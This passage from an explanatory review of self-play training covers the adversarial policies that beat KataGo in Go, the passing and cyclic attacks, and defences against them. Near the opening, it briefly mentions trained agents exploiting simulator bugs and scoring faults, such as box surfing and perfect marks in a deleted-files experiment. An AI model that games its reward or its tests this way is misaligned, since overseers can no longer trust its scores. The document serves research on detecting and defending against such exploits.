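The perfect marks in the deleted-files experiment appeared suddenly after several generations, and the tenfold jump was just as conspicuous. A sudden drop in game length can also be a warning. One bug that Roth and colleagues planted in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle lets a player put a large disk on a smaller one and finish in far fewer moves. Exploits can leave such signs, but nobody seems to have measured how often people can detect exploits this way.

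Self-play can hide the jump in win rate that an exploit would otherwise cause, because both players may learn the exploit together and stay near 50%. Matches against a fixed earlier version avoid this problem. Scores can also be misleading when the two sides differ. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to prevent box surfing, probably because small teams often lacked the time to lock every box.

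Game-specific statistics can help reveal exploits, but the changes may be subtle. Baker and colleagues tracked how far objects moved and how many the players locked. Box surfing increased box movement only slightly, while the defence against it caused a clearer increase in locked boxes. Short games can also have ordinary causes, such as better guessing in Taboo or the invalid moves that probably ended many of SPIRAL's early games.

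## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The hide-and-seek players won by exploiting faults in their simulator. A player can also exploit faults in its opponent, and a program that has only played itself may have faults that its training games never exposed. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, lost nearly every game to an attacker that beginners could beat.

### Why beating yourself isn't enough

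Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that self-play assumes that if a new version beats the last one, it also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds if results follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Self-play training can fail to improve a policy in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a policy always plays rock. Training against it produces a policy that always plays paper, the next version always plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so every label is correct, but after three rounds of training the policy is back where it started.

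Exploitability is a better measure of strength in a zero-sum game. It is the difference between what the best possible opponent scores against a policy and what that opponent would score against perfect play. Rock-paper-scissors with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives these values:

| Policy | Best reply | Exploitability | Average score against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |
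| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Paper | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 |
| One third each | Any | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for all three policies, so self-play results can't tell them apart.

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games, and Go, with about $10^{172}$ possible positions, is far too large. They can instead train an attacker, whose results set a lower limit on its victim's exploitability. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an attacker that wins 97% of its games and plays each colour equally often averages +0.94, so its victim's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

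### The spinning top

Such loops may be more common at some skill levels than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, picture a game of skill as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in loops. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends, because few strategies are close to perfect and few lose to everything.

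The researchers prove that Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each player uses the stones on its own half of the board to spell out an identity number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that determines the winner, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a giant loop. No sensible player would behave like this, so we can learn little from the proof about loops among good players.

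To study real play, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players per game, mostly search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. Games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four had the expected shape. If the account is right, stronger programs should need less protection against loops, and a superhuman Go program might need very little.

### Training an attacker against KataGo

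In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

The attacker started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and trained only on its own moves. It chose those moves with a tree search that worked much like AlphaZero's on the attacker's turns. On KataGo's turns, the search sampled a reply from KataGo's network, so the attacker planned against its actual opponent instead of a copy of itself.

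An attacker that loses every game learns little, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. Later they also let KataGo search more, which they measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

### The passing attack

Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory. They capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting.

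Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computer Go, in which a program scores the board without the players agreeing on which stones are dead. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost most of its territory because of the scattered stones.

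The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, which plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

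Critics called the attack unfair. One argued in a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, that KataGo would have won under the rules people use and that the attack relied on technicalities, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rules used in the attack more often than under most others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off the options that make it pass more readily against people.

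KataGo therefore lost the game it was set up to play. But its mistake was about when to stop, not which stones were safe, and a little search corrected it. Even when the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly, the attacker's win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits to 8% when it used 16.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacker's games were very different from those in KataGo's self-play. A neural network could judge the positions, since the attacker's own network predicted the results almost perfectly.

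### The cyclic attack

The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original and won every game against the first attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the patch as a way to keep new attackers from getting stuck on the passing trick. A new attacker trained against the patched program learned a different strategy.

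The new attacker begins by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend, and the attacker captures the ring. The researchers call this the cyclic attack, after the shape of the captured group. In one game, KataGo could have saved its stones as late as move 189 with a reply that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before the capture.

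| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

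The complaint about scoring doesn't apply to this attack, because the attacker captures the ring during play, and captured stones are removed under human rules too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a professional the win.

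### Why amateurs could beat the attacker

Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of KataGo's total. KataGo had needed only 513 processor-days to beat ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. That much computing could have produced a strong ordinary player, so the attacker's wins alone don't show that it was exploiting a weakness.

The two attackers that beat KataGo are weak at Go themselves. A novice on the research team beat both, and the cyclic attacker ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games against the public. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it falls far behind anyone who sees the trap coming. Its search was also designed for opponents who reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because their attacks often transferred poorly even between versions of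 KataGo.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so no single rating scale can describe these results. Wang and colleagues present this loop as evidence against the idea that Go has fewer loops at high levels of skill. The spinning top description could still be correct, because its narrow tip represents nearly perfect strategies, and KataGo may be well below that level despite being better than every human. Such a loop was also unlikely to appear among the players that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled, because none had trained specifically to beat one opponent.

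### Three defences

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. Each stopped the original attack or nearly did, but none withstood an attacker trained against the defended program.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had introduced the first of these defenses. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In the games that *Adversarial policies in Go* lists, a network from May 2023 beat the original cyclic attacker 94.1% of the time, even without search.

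For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The attacker was KataGo's opponent in 18% of its games, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might learn a local test for safe groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer Go program from scratch and estimate that, with enough search, it plays as well as the best humans.

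| Program under attack | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

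In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But the attackers kept finding variations on the ring that look minor to a person, and training KataGo on one variation didn't reliably protect it from the next.

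Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues infer by elimination that self-play is a likely cause, but they acknowledge that deep learning in general could be the cause instead. Attacking an equally strong program that had learned without self-play would help to distinguish between these explanations. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether the networks of 2026 have the same weakness.

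### What self-play labels miss

Self-play labels only the positions it reaches, and rings are normally very rare. Even when one appears, the label may be wrong because both players have the same weakness. If neither detects that the ring can be captured, its owner usually keeps the stones, and the results suggest that the ring was safe.

Suppose a player with a threatened ring can either defend it or take territory elsewhere. If a trainer compares the two moves in paired trials, as in the Nim example, the label depends on the opponent. The win rates here are invented:

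| Opponent for the rest of the game | Wins after defending | Wins after taking territory | Pairs that favour defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the player | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| A cyclic attacker | 95% | 3% | 99.8% |

In this example, defending wins more often overall only if at least about 10% of games from this position are against the attacker. KataGo takes its move labels from search instead of pairs, but the search relies on the same network's estimates, so it can repeat the same mistake.

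Training must reach the right positions, but that may not be enough. KataGo's later training included many ring-shaped groups of stones with correct results, and it still lost to attacks that used new kinds of ring.

### Past copies, populations and exploiters

The least resource-intensive remedy is to keep old versions as opponents, which takes some storage and some games against weaker players. Against an equal mix of past rock, paper and scissors players, every choice averages zero, so training no longer pushes the policy from rock to paper to scissors and back. In the nine-round contest, KataGo continued to beat attackers from earlier rounds, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to old games remaining in its training data. But playing against past copies can't reveal a weakness that none of them exploited.

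A population of different players covers more strategies. One family of methods, policy-space response oracles, records how every player does against every other and calculates an equilibrium mix of players. It then trains a new player against that mix, adds it to the population and repeats. Balduzzi and colleagues found that two such methods greatly outperformed self-play in games based on Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited resources among several battlefields. According to *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), the players need to differ in useful ways, because a population without enough variety can get trapped in loops that are easy to exploit.

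Each new player needs its own training, and the number of pairings grows from 45 for 10 players to 4,950 for 100. Czarnecki and colleagues found that small populations cycled among strategies, while populations above a critical size nearly always reached the strongest strategies in their sampled games of skill. In a large game, nobody can calculate the critical size in advance.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league that included dedicated exploiters, players whose purpose was to find weaknesses in other players. The nine-round contest in Go used the same idea with one attacker at a time, and training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend finding ways to produce varied attacks with less computing. They also suggest algorithms that aim for an equilibrium, such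 as the counterfactual regret minimization used in Werewolf, but they didn't test any of these in Go.

Some experiments with language models have used parts of these remedies. Ye and colleagues used mixed opponents in their Werewolf games, SCO-PAL used older copies in its later rounds, and *SPC* used a "sneaky" generator that acts much like an exploiter. None of these researchers appear to have trained a new attacker against the finished model, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, so it is still unknown how exploitable these models are.
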